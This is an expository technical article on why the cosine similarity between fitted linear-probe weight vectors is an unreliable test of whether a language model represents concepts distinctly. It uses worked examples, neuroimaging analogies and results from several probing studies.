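# Why cosine similarity between fitted probe weight vectors is an unreliable test of concept distinctness

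## What does it mean to compare two probes by the angle between their weights?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called an activation. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, d is 2,048. Linear probing is a common way to find out what information these vectors contain. A researcher collects activations from texts that have some property, such as being in the past tense, and from texts that lack it, then fits a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the property from the activation. If the probe works on texts it was not fitted to, a linear rule can read the property from that layer's activations.

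A fitted probe has one weight for each of the d numbers. Two probes fitted at the same layer therefore have the same number of weights, so a researcher can treat their weight vectors as arrows in the same space and measure the angle between them. Many researchers take a wide angle as evidence that the model represents two concepts separately, and a narrow angle as evidence that it represents only one.

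### From activations to a cosine

As a toy example with d = 2, suppose two past-tense sentences produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two present-tense sentences produce (1, 1) and (3, 3).

The probe multiplies each number in an activation x by the matching weight in w, sums the products and adds a constant b. If the resulting score, w·x + b, is positive, the probe classifies the sentence as past tense. With w = (1, −1) and b = −1, both past-tense sentences score 1 and both present-tense sentences score −1, so the probe classifies all four correctly.

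Logistic regression is the usual method for choosing the weights. It converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 1 becomes 73% and a score of −1 becomes 27%. It then finds the weights and constant that make the correct labels most probable. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted probes that predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct. They minimized the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))) over the training examples, where y is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. This penalty is called regularization, and λ sets its strength. For an example with y = +1, the log term is 0.31 if the score is 1 and 1.31 if the score is −1.

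The difference of means, written δ, requires no fitting. The past-tense activations average (4, 2) and the present-tense ones average (2, 2), so δ = (2, 0). Some papers use δ directly as the vector for a concept, including *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025).

The covariance of two numbers in an activation is the average product of their deviations from their means. Within each tense of the toy data, one sentence lies 1 below that tense's average on both numbers and the other lies 1 above on both, so the covariance is 1. The within-class covariance matrix Σ_W contains the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair, and here every entry is 1. The total covariance Σ uses deviations from the average of all four sentences, (3, 2). The variance of the first number rises to 2 because it now includes the gap between the tenses, while the other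 entries stay at 1.

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For the probe weights (1, −1) and the difference of means (2, 0), the cosine is 2/(1.41 × 2), or 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The constant b does not affect the cosine. Its sign depends on which class the researcher labels positive, which is why *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) describes a probe's weight vector as pointing in the direction of the concept only "up to a sign".

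AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. With δ as the weights, the past-tense sentences score 6 and 10 and the present-tense ones 2 and 6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.875. The weights (1, −1) reach 1.0. Even this tiny dataset yields two vectors for tense that lie 45 degrees apart: the weights that predict tense from the activations, and the shift in the activations when the tense changes.

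### The inference under test

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) states the inference as a rule. It fits six probes, one for each category of a psychological theory of morality (care, fairness, loyalty and so on), and averages the cosines between their weight vectors. An average near 1 counts as "collapse", meaning the model detects that a text is about morality but does not distinguish the categories. An average near 0 counts as "isolation", and intermediate values with some structure count as "integration". The six moral probes averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model keeps the moral categories separate but related.

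Other researchers use different cutoffs. Azizian and colleagues compared probes for correct answers across seven question sets, from trivia to arithmetic, and called cosines below 0.5 near-orthogonal. Most pairs fell in that range, and they concluded that models represent truthfulness separately for different tasks. By that standard the moral probes, with a cosine of 0.26, would also be near-orthogonal, although Reblitz-Richardson sees a shared component in them. Azizian and colleagues also found that probes often performed badly on question sets other than their own, but the cosine predicted this only moderately, with a correlation of 0.59. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, cite a cosine of −0.003 among their reasons for calling what a historical persona would endorse "a distinct axis from truth".

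*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes ordinary cosine similarity as unreliable for comparing directions in a model's activations. Konz and colleagues declined to use it across separately trained networks because each network may arrange its activations along different axes.

A study of driving scenes shows in more detail how the comparison works in practice. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, wanted to know why small models that take both images and text fail simple questions about traffic. They used a driving simulator to render sets of images that are identical except for one feature. Their four concepts each came in two data categories:

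| Concept | One category | The other category |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is a pedestrian there? | Is a traffic barrel there? |
| Count | Zero to four pedestrians | Zero to four barrels |
| Spatial relationship | Which of a truck's blinkers is on | Which side of the road a pedestrian is on |
| Orientation | Pedestrian faces left or right | Bicycle faces left or right |

For each class and distance, the researchers rendered 500 images, fitted probes on 400 and tested them on 50 from a simulated town not in the training images. They did this for six models with fewer than four billion parameters, two of which are training variants of the same model. For the cosine comparison, they used probes from the last layer, for objects 5 meters away, and only the weights that apply to the last token, where the model produces its answer. A count probe has a separate set of weights for each number of objects,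 so they subtracted the weights for one object from the weights for two.

The researchers reasoned that if the pedestrian probe and the barrel probe both capture presence in general, their weights should have a high cosine. The results partly supported this. In a grid comparing all eight categories, the probes for the two categories of each concept had weights more similar to each other than to those of the other probes. The orientation pair had cosines of only 0.12 to 0.16, which the researchers attributed to probes that could barely distinguish left from right. In InternVL3.5, the probes for presence and spatial relationship classified well, yet the cosines within those pairs were much lower than in the other models. The researchers speculated that InternVL3.5 encodes which object is present more than the general fact that something is present.

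They also cautioned that the datasets are only proxies for the underlying concepts, so even two categories of one concept should not be expected to reach a cosine of 1. This weakens the speculation about InternVL3.5. If a change of dataset can lower the cosine by an unknown amount, a low value may reflect the images and not the way the model represents presence. In the same study, InternVL3.5's pedestrian probe was right on 81.5% of 168 real street photographs, about the same as the 82.1% for Ovis2.5, another of the six models. This result adds little evidence about the speculation because the photographs again tested for pedestrians. Running the pedestrian probe on barrels would test the speculation more directly.

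### What "distinct" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "distinct" for at least three properties, which call for different evidence.

Two concepts may be separable in the world, meaning that their labels can vary independently, and we can check this without examining a model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian do not qualify, because a word cannot undergo both.

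Two concepts may also be separately readable from a model's activations, meaning that some probe detects one of them and carries no information about the other. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested for this on generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others.

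Finally, two concepts may be separately changeable, meaning that an intervention inside the model can alter one and leave the other alone. Readability does not guarantee this. Mueller and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active features. Most of these features responded to a single concept. When the researchers steered the model by artificially raising the feature most closely tied to a concept, that concept changed as intended, but unrelated concepts often changed too. Average selectivity, the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on all other concepts, ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across their main tests, so the combined side effects typically outweighed the intended effect. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, which rules out interference between features as the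 explanation. Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two features occupy separate spaces does not show that each controls only one concept.

Theodoridis and colleagues also tried steering, using their probe weights as the steering vectors. In one example, the model stopped mentioning a man crossing the road but still described the rest of the street correctly. They took such results as evidence that models encode these concepts orthogonally to others. But they relied on selected examples, without the systematic count of side effects that Mueller and colleagues made.

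A cosine between weight vectors does not directly measure any of these properties. It cannot establish whether one label can apply without the other in the world, and it depends on how the researcher builds the datasets. In Reblitz-Richardson, the average cosine between non-moral probes was 0.013 when each concept had its own closely matched neutral sentences. When all six non-moral concepts shared one pool of 40 neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53 with no change to the model, about twice the value for the moral categories.

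The cosine can also change when the probes' scores do not, because it depends on the units of the activations. Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we halve the second number in every activation and double the second weight in both probes to compensate, every score stays the same, but the weights become (1, 2) and (1, −2) and the cosine becomes −0.6. Park and colleagues show that, at a model's final layer, one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the activations and undo it in the vectors for the output words without changing any predicted probability. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the coordinates in which a researcher computes the cosine.

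Computing a cosine does not test changeability, because it involves no intervention on the model. Park and colleagues also distinguish the vector that measures a concept from the vector that changes it, and the two coincide only under a suitable choice of geometry. The angle between two measuring vectors may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of steering the model.

### The running case: what a character believes and what is true

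These distinctions matter a lot for social concepts, where two labels can agree most of the time. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and her brother moves them to a coat pocket. The claim "the keys are in the drawer" is now false, but Anna still believes it. If her brother leaves the keys alone, her belief is true. Researchers can fit one probe for whether a claim is true in the story and another for whether the character believes it. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), for example, fits separate probes for two belief labels, one of them the protagonist's, in a model that processes video.

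The truth probe is meant to capture the model's own view of the facts, meaning whatever in the activations tracks whether a claim is true. This need not imply that the model holds beliefs as a person does. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word "belief" with a similar reservation.

False-belief stories prove that a character's belief can differ from the truth. We still need to test whether we can read each concept from a given model's activations without the other, and whether we can change one alone. Ordinary stories help little with this because truth and belief usually agree in them. If the two agree in 90 stories out of 100, a probe that reads only the facts, but reads them perfectly, will also be right about the character's belief 90% of the time.

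A researcher who relies on the cosine can make two errors. The first, false separation, is concluding from a low cosine that the model represents two concepts when the probes are reading the same one. In Anna's case, the researcher would conclude that the model tracks her belief when it tracks only the keys. The second, false identity, is concluding from a high cosine that the model represents one concept when it represents two. The researcher would then report that the model does not distinguish Anna's belief from the facts, although its activations encode both.

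## Why can a probe's weights point away from the concept it detects?

In the toy data on tense, only the first number in each activation changed between past and present, yet the best weights were (1, −1), which weight the second number as heavily as the first. Good weights have to pick up the concept and also cancel anything else that would blur the score, and the cancelling can account for most of the weight vector.

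Researchers who decode brain recordings described this problem years before linear probes became common in the study of language models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine a recording with two channels. Channel x₁ picks up the brain signal of interest s plus a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. Channel x₂ picks up only the distractor, so x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Anyone who took a large weight as a sign of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it. This mistake could do serious harm if, in an example Haufe and colleagues mention, a surgeon used a map of classifier weights to decide where to cut.

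The tense data have the same structure. Let s be 2 for past-tense sentences and 0 for present-tense ones, and let d be 1 for one sentence of each tense and 3 for the other. Each of the four activations is then (s + d, d).

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector w a filter, because multiplying the data by it extracts the signal. They distinguish it from the activation pattern a, which describes how the data change when the signal changes. In the two-channel case, the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because a stronger brain signal raises x₁ and does not change x₂.

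A short calculation converts a filter into its pattern. Measure every activation x from the overall average, so that the probe's score is s = w·x. Now split x into a part that follows the score and a remainder ε that is uncorrelated with it:

x = a s + ε

Multiply both sides by s and average over the data. The left side becomes Σw, where Σ is the total covariance. On the right, the ε term averages to zero and leaves a times the variance of the score. So

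a = Σw / Var(s)

Each entry of the pattern is thus the covariance between one number in the activation and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. For the tense data, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first number changes with tense.

The formula implies that the dot product of w and a is always 1, so the filter w and its pattern a can never be exactly perpendicular, though they can be arbitrarily close to it. It also implies that they point the same way for every concept only if the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

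### Deriving the weights

Linear discriminant analysis, an older relative of logistic regression, shows where the weights come from. Two quantities determine how well a probe's scores separate two classes. One is the gap between the average scores of the classes, which is w·δ. The other is the variance of the scores within a class, which is wᵀΣ_W w. The discriminant chooses w to make the squared gap as large as possible relative to the variance:

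maximize (w·δ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ_W w = cδ, where c is a number that affects only the length of w. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ_W gives

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹δ

The symbol ∝ means "points in the same direction as". The weights are the difference between the class means, corrected for how activations vary together within each class.

The intermediate step, Σ_W w = cδ, shows that multiplying the weights by the covariance Σ_W undoes the correction and recovers the direction of the difference of means, δ. Multiplying by the total covariance Σ also gives a vector along δ, because Σ equals Σ_W plus a term that turns any vector into a multiple of δ. For a linear discriminant, the activation pattern therefore points in the same direction as the difference of means.

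Most probes use logistic regression instead. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the true log-odds are a linear function of the activation with weights Σ_W⁻¹δ, and unpenalized logistic regression approaches this direction as the amount of data grows. For other data, or with regularization, Σw matches δ only approximately, and a very strong penalty turns w itself toward δ.

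### A two-dimensional example

Haufe and colleagues give a numerical example chosen to make the effect easy to see. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so δ = (3, 0) and x₂ has the same average in both classes. The within-class covariance has the rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15).

To invert a two-by-two matrix, we swap the diagonal entries, reverse the signs of the others and divide by the determinant, here 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063. The division affects only the length of w, so we can skip it and use the rows (0.15, 0.30) and (0.30, 1.02). Multiplying by (3, 0) gives (0.45, 0.90), so w ∝ (1, 2). The second number has twice the weight of the first, even though the first carries all the information about the class and the second carries none. As a check, Σ_W times (1, 2) is (0.42, 0), which points along δ again.

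x₂ gets a weight of 2 because, within a class, when x₂ is 1 above its average, x₁ is on average 2 below its own. Adding twice x₂ to x₁ therefore removes the noise they share. This lowers the score's variance within each class from 1.02 for x₁ alone to 0.42, while the gap between the class averages stays at 3. With normally distributed classes of equal size, the error rate falls from about 7% to about 1%. In Haufe and colleagues' simulated sample, the class label had a correlation of 0.83 with x₁, 0.04 with x₂ and 0.92 with the discriminant's score.

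The weights (1, 2) lie 63 degrees from δ, but they classify better than weights along δ would. The angle is a problem only if researchers treat the direction of the weights as the direction of the concept, as they do when they compare two probes by cosine similarity.

### One concept, two directions

Suppose the concept is whether Anna believes a claim about her keys, and the stories in the dataset vary in length. Suppose also that a longer story moves the activations along (2, −1), and that x₁ has noise of its own. In suitable amounts, these two sources of variation produce the covariance matrix above. The probe's weights (1, 2) are perpendicular to (2, −1), so story length doesn't affect the score.

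Another researcher collects stories of equal length that vary in formality, and formality moves the activations along (2, 1). Anna's belief still shifts the activations by (3, 0). Only the sign of the covariance between x₁ and x₂ changes, from −0.30 to +0.30. The same calculation now gives w ∝ (1, −2), which is perpendicular to the formality direction.

The cosine between the two probes is (1 × 1 + 2 × (−2))/5, or −0.6, so their weights point 127 degrees apart, even though both detect the same concept in the same model with an error rate of about 1% on their own stories. By any of the cutoffs in use, this would count as strong evidence for two representations. Yet the first researcher's probe still has an AUROC of 0.90 on the second set of stories, because the concept shifts its score by 3 there too and formality only adds noise. If a third set of stories varied length and formality independently,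 each with half the variance it had before, the covariances would cancel and the weights would be (1, 0), exactly along δ.

So a false separation requires no difference in how the model represents the concept. It is enough for the datasets to contain different distractors.

### Two concepts, one direction

Suppose we add another concept to the first set of stories and keep the same covariance. x₁ tracks whether a claim is true, with δ = (3, 0), and x₂ tracks whether Anna believes it, with δ = (0, 3). The two mean differences are perpendicular, so the model represents the concepts in clearly distinct directions. Multiplying the inverse covariance by (0, 3) gives belief weights of (1, 3.4). Their cosine with the truth weights (1, 2) is 7.8/(2.24 × 3.54), or 0.98.

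| Case | Difference of means | Covariance of x₁ and x₂ | Probe weights | Cosine with (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | (3, 0) | −0.30 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Same concept, different distractor | (3, 0) | +0.30 | (1, −2) | −0.6 |
| Different concept, same noise | (0, 3) | −0.30 | (1, 3.4) | 0.98 |

The weights nearly coincide because both probes rely on the direction in which activations vary least within a class. That direction is (1, 3.2), where the variance is 0.06, compared with 1.11 in the direction of greatest variance. Only a small part of the difference between true and false statements lies along (1, 3.2), but because the variance there is so low, that part is more useful to a classifier than the larger part elsewhere.

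The high cosine does reflect a real defect in the truth probe. The probe's score rises by 3 when a claim becomes true and by 6 when Anna comes to believe it, so it would classify the belief data almost perfectly, as a transfer test would show. But neither the cosine nor the transfer result would justify concluding that the model has only one concept, because the defect comes from fitting the truth probe on data in which Anna's belief never varied. If a single dataset varies truth and belief independently, belief becomes another distractor for the truth probe to cancel. The discriminant then gives weights of about (1, 0.13) for truth and (0.09, 1) for belief, and the cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.21.

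### Nearly parallel probes that do not interfere

Even probes that ignore each other's concept can be nearly parallel. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove this for a simple model of how networks store information. They assume that an activation is a sum of representation vectors, one for each feature of the text, multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

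x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

The dot product of x with a probe vector bᵢ reads feature i correctly if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is close to 0 for every other feature j, where aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' representation vectors. These conditions relate probe vectors to representation vectors, but they don't directly limit the angle between two probe vectors or between two representation vectors.

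Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, let the representation vectors be (1, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for happy, which are 45 degrees apart. The probe vectors (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy read both features perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector, but they are 135 degrees apart.

Their Proposition 9 takes this to an extreme. It concerns texts in which at most k of the m features are present at once, and it requires every reading to be correct to within a chosen error. Under those conditions, there are arrangements in which three things hold at once, each to any desired closeness:

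- Every feature's probe vector is almost perpendicular to its own representation vector.
- All the representation vectors point in almost the same direction.
- All the probe vectors point in almost the same direction.

The proof constructs such an arrangement from nearly perpendicular unit vectors, with one vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra vectors, a* and b*. It sets aᵢ = cᵢ + t a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + t b*, where t is a fixed number. The large shared parts, t a* and t b*, make the representation vectors similar to one another and the probe vectors similar to one another. But because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular, the shared parts contribute almost nothing to a reading, which comes almost entirely from the small individual parts cᵢ.

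Four dimensions are enough to see it with two features and t = 3:

| | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each probe vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other feature's. If feature 1 has strength 0.5 and feature 2 has strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 1, 4.5, 0) and the probes return 0.5 and 1. Yet the cosine between the two probe vectors is 0.9, and the cosine between each probe vector and its own feature's representation vector is 0.1.

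For fixed tolerances, the number of dimensions this arrangement needs grows as k² log m. Garg and colleagues obtain the same rate, with a smaller constant, when each feature's probe and representation vectors are identical. So a shortage of dimensions does not rule out the arrangement.

The result shows that such probe vectors exist, but fitting a classifier may not find them. In the four-dimensional example, the last number of every activation is zero, so the weight of 3 on it has no effect on the readings, and a penalty on large weights would remove it. The shortest vectors that read the two features are (10, −9, 3, 0)/19 and (−9, 10, 3, 0)/19. They give the same readings as before, but their cosine is −0.9, which is also uninformative.

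Proposition 11 gives conditions under which a probe's weights point nearly the same way as the representation of the concept it detects. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and every reading is correct to within ε, the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector is at least (1 − ε)/γ². This is because their dot product is at least 1 − ε and the product of their lengths is at most γ². When ε is near 0 and γ is near 1, the two vectors nearly coincide. Since each probe must also ignore other features, the cosines between different features' probe vectors go to 0 as ε approaches 0 and γ approaches 1.

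However, this guarantee weakens quickly as the allowed vector length increases. With readings correct to within 0.01 and γ = 1, the proposition limits the cosine between different features to about 0.15. Allowing vectors to be 10% longer raises the limit to about 0.59.

Sparse autoencoders use one set of weights to detect a feature in an activation and another to write it back, and researchers have wondered which set gives the feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues note that the distinction between probe vectors and representation vectors resolves this, since a feature has both and they can differ.

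### How far apart weights and patterns are in practice

The examples so far use hand-picked numbers, but Haufe and colleagues also tested the effect in larger simulations. They generated 100 datasets, each with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal of interest appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They fitted logistic regression with no penalty and with two kinds of penalty. The correlation between the weights and the signal's true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, and 0.65 and 0.76 with the two penalties. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

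All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where the signal was absent. These weights were so stable across the 100 datasets that they would have been significant in a statistical test. A weight that recurs in every fit may therefore reflect a distractor rather than the signal.

Physics predicts well how electrical activity from one place in the brain spreads to the scalp. Haufe and colleagues used this to check the patterns and filters for five components of a common brain rhythm, which they extracted from a real five-minute recording of a resting person. A single source in the brain reproduced each pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98. For the filters, the best correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56.

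Language models show a similar gap. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They then copied single activations from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression probe for every task at each of three layers to predict this outcome from the copied activation, making 150 probes in total. At the main layer, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

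The median cosine between a probe's weights and its own activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, which correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models. That is close to the value the algebra guarantees for a linear discriminant, so it mostly confirms that regularized logistic regression behaves similarly. The algebra does not guarantee the low cosines between weights and pattern, which show that a typical probe's weights in this study are closer to perpendicular than parallel to the change the probe detects.

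A gap this size leaves the cosine between two probes almost unconstrained. Two weight vectors that each have a cosine of 0.30 with the same pattern can have any cosine with each other from −0.82 to 1. Two weight vectors can also be parallel when their patterns are perpendicular. Proposition 11 doesn't help much. Because a weight vector and its pattern always have a dot product of 1, a cosine of 0.30 means that the product of their lengths is 3.3. If we treat the patterns as representation vectors and make the two lengths equal, the proposition allows cosines of up to 0.95 between probes for different features.

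Other researchers have also found that probe weights and mean differences can give different cosines on the same data. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied three kinds of wrong answers to medical exam questions: errors of fact, errors of logic, and wrong answers to questions that the model usually gets right. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean differences between correct answers and each kind of error had an average cosine of 0.82 with one another, while Liu reports cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 for probe weights. Accuracy in telling the three kinds apart was nearly the same, at 51.2% with probe weights and 51.5% in the main analysis (chance was 33.3%). Liu takes this as a sign that successful decoding does not identify a unique direction to intervene on.

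In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion that depends on the choice of vector. They wrote pairs of prompts that framed the same question differently. For example, one prompt said that the answer would be scored, and the other said that a friend was asking casually. Six such contrasts gave six probes, covering states such as perceived risk and the audience's expertise. Across five models, no two probes had a cosine similarity above 0.25 in absolute value, and the average was below 0.06. They conclude that the six states are structurally independent.

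The differences of means looked quite different. A single component explained 68% to 97% of their variance, which Li and colleagues describe as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt. They consider the probes the better guide because fitting isolates what is specific to each contrast. Haufe and colleagues' argument supports the opposite view, because patterns show how the activations change, and filters can have low cosines even when their patterns largely overlap. However, the component's large share of the variance doesn't prove that the contrasts share a signal, since one contrast with a very large effect could also produce it.

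Another problem is that some of the cosines compare probes from different layers, because Li and colleagues took each probe from the layer where it worked best. In one model, the probe for effort worked best at layer 4 and the one for audience expertise at layer 18. To argue for independence, they also steered the models with the probe weights and found effects that varied by contrast, which is more relevant evidence than the cosines.

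### When weights are less misleading

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, question whether weights are as uninformative as Haufe and colleagues' examples suggest. They object that those examples have unusually weak signals relative to the noise. To test this, they took a recording from electrodes inside a resting patient's brain, divided it into trials of two made-up conditions, and added an artificial signal to one condition. The noise was therefore realistic, and they knew which channels contained the signal. They varied the signal's strength and how many of the 38 channels contained it, then fitted two kinds of linear classifier.

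Channels without a signal received misleadingly high weights mainly when the signal was weak, and the problem disappeared when the signal was strong. The cosine between the weights and the true signal averaged 0.66 for one classifier and 0.58 for the other. When the researchers summarized the weights by channel, the cosines rose to 0.84 and 0.72. They conclude that weights can sometimes serve as a proxy for the signal, but that it is not straightforward to tell whether they do in a given dataset.

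This is reassuring if the goal is to find which channels matter, but less so if the goal is to compare two probes, since a cosine of 0.66 is still an angle of 49 degrees. The per-channel figures are higher partly because the summary averages the absolute values of the weights, so opposite signs can't lower the cosine. In the example of Anna's belief, the summary would make the weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) identical.

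*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) does find close agreement between probe weights and the difference of means in a language model. It looks for directions that distinguish reasoning from memorization in activations with 1,024 dimensions. The cosine between the two vectors averaged 0.85 across layers and never fell below 0.75. The classes were also very easy to separate, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for either vector from the start. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes had a harder task and much lower cosines, which fits Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's view that signal strength matters.

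This probably results from how the probe is fitted. The formula for the discriminant does not predict it, since a stronger signal makes δ longer without changing the direction of Σ_W⁻¹δ. But when two classes are far apart, many weight vectors separate the training examples perfectly, and cancelling noise helps little. The penalty then favors short weight vectors, and the shortest vector that produces a given gap between the class averages points along δ. If this explanation is right, the agreement depends on the fitting method as well as on the model, and high accuracy alone does not guarantee it.

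A researcher can check a particular probe by multiplying its weights w by Σ, the covariance of the activations used to fit it, and computing the cosine between w and Σw. A cosine of 0.95 would mean that the weights approximate the pattern reasonably well on those data, whereas at 0.30 most of the weight vector serves to cancel something else.

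## How much do the fitted weights depend on the data sample and the regularization?

The formula w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹δ uses the true class means and covariance, but researchers have to estimate these from a sample, which often has fewer examples than an activation has dimensions. The fitted weights then also depend on which texts are in the sample and on how strongly the fitting method penalizes large weights. Either can change the cosine between two probes even when the model, the concept and the kind of text stay the same.

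### Fewer examples than dimensions

Let X be the matrix with d columns whose rows are the n training activations. Then Xw gives the scores of all n examples, apart from the constant b. If a vector u is perpendicular to every training activation, then Xu = 0, and so X(w + u) = Xw + Xu = Xw. Adding u to the weights therefore changes none of the training scores, so w and w + u fit the training data equally well.

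When a probe has fewer training examples (n) than dimensions (d), some nonzero vectors are orthogonal to every example, because n examples span at most n dimensions. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, these vectors form a subspace of at least 3,896 dimensions. Adding any of them to the fitted weights, at any length, doesn't change the probe's accuracy on the training data.

A small change to the tense data shows how this affects the cosine. Give every activation a third number that copies the second, so that the past-tense sentences become (3, 1, 1) and (5, 3, 3) and the present-tense ones become (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3). All four are perpendicular to u = (0, 1, −1). The free dimension here comes from the copied number rather than a shortage of examples, but it has the same effect. The weights (1, −1, 0) classify all four sentences correctly, and (1, −1, 0) + 10u = (1, 9, −10) gives the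 same scores, yet the cosine between the two weight vectors is −0.42.

A penalty on large weights removes the ambiguity. A component perpendicular to every training activation makes the weight vector longer without changing any training score, so a penalized fit never includes one. In the example, the shortest weight vector that produces the same scores is (1, −0.5, −0.5). Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) therefore treat penalized logistic regression as having a single best solution for a given dataset in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*.

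The solution is unique only because the method penalizes long vectors; the data contain no information about the free dimensions. Which vector is shortest also depends on the units. If we multiplied the third number by 10 in every activation, nearly all the weight on the two copies would move to the third number. Many researchers divide each number by its standard deviation before fitting, which keeps a few high-variance numbers from dominating the penalty. This is a sensible choice of units, but other choices could give different weights.

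Suppose two researchers each fit a penalized probe for Anna's belief, using different samples of 200 stories. Each weight vector lies in the span of the 200 activations used to fit it, which has at most 200 dimensions out of 4,096. The two spans will differ, so the weights will differ too, even if both samples come from the same source.

### Separable classes and the maximum margin

If some weights classify every training example correctly, logistic regression without a penalty has no best fit. In the original tense data, the weights (1, −1) with b = −1 give a loss of 0.31 per sentence. Multiplying the weights and b by 2 lowers the loss to 0.13, and multiplying them by 10 lowers it to 0.00005. Scaling them up further always lowers the loss but never brings it to zero, so the weights keep growing until the software stops.

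The length of the weights doesn't affect a cosine, but their direction also changes as they grow. The examples closest to the boundary between the classes come to account for almost all of the remaining loss, and further training mostly moves the boundary away from them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that under this method the weights approach the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples.

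Adding a single text can change that direction. For the tense data, the direction is (1, −1). Adding one past-tense sentence with the activation (4, 3) rotates it by 18 degrees to (2, −1), even though (1, −1) would still separate the tenses with a slightly different b.

Perfect separation is common with real activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted unpenalized logistic regression probes to an image-recognition network's activations for 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81%.

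Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that different optimization algorithms can reach different solutions in this situation. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, gave weights with a single central peak, while Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, tended to give weights with two peaks. So even with the same 100 images, a probe's direction depends partly on the algorithm.

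The fitted weights also depend on sample size. With 10 training examples, the weights w were nearly identical to the difference of means δ, but with 50 they were not. Close agreement between w and δ may therefore mean only that the sample was too small for the fit to capture how activations vary within a class.

A linear rule can separate examples even when they outnumber the dimensions. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, cite the standard theoretical limit of two examples per dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear rule can typically separate up to about 8,200 examples, even with random labels.

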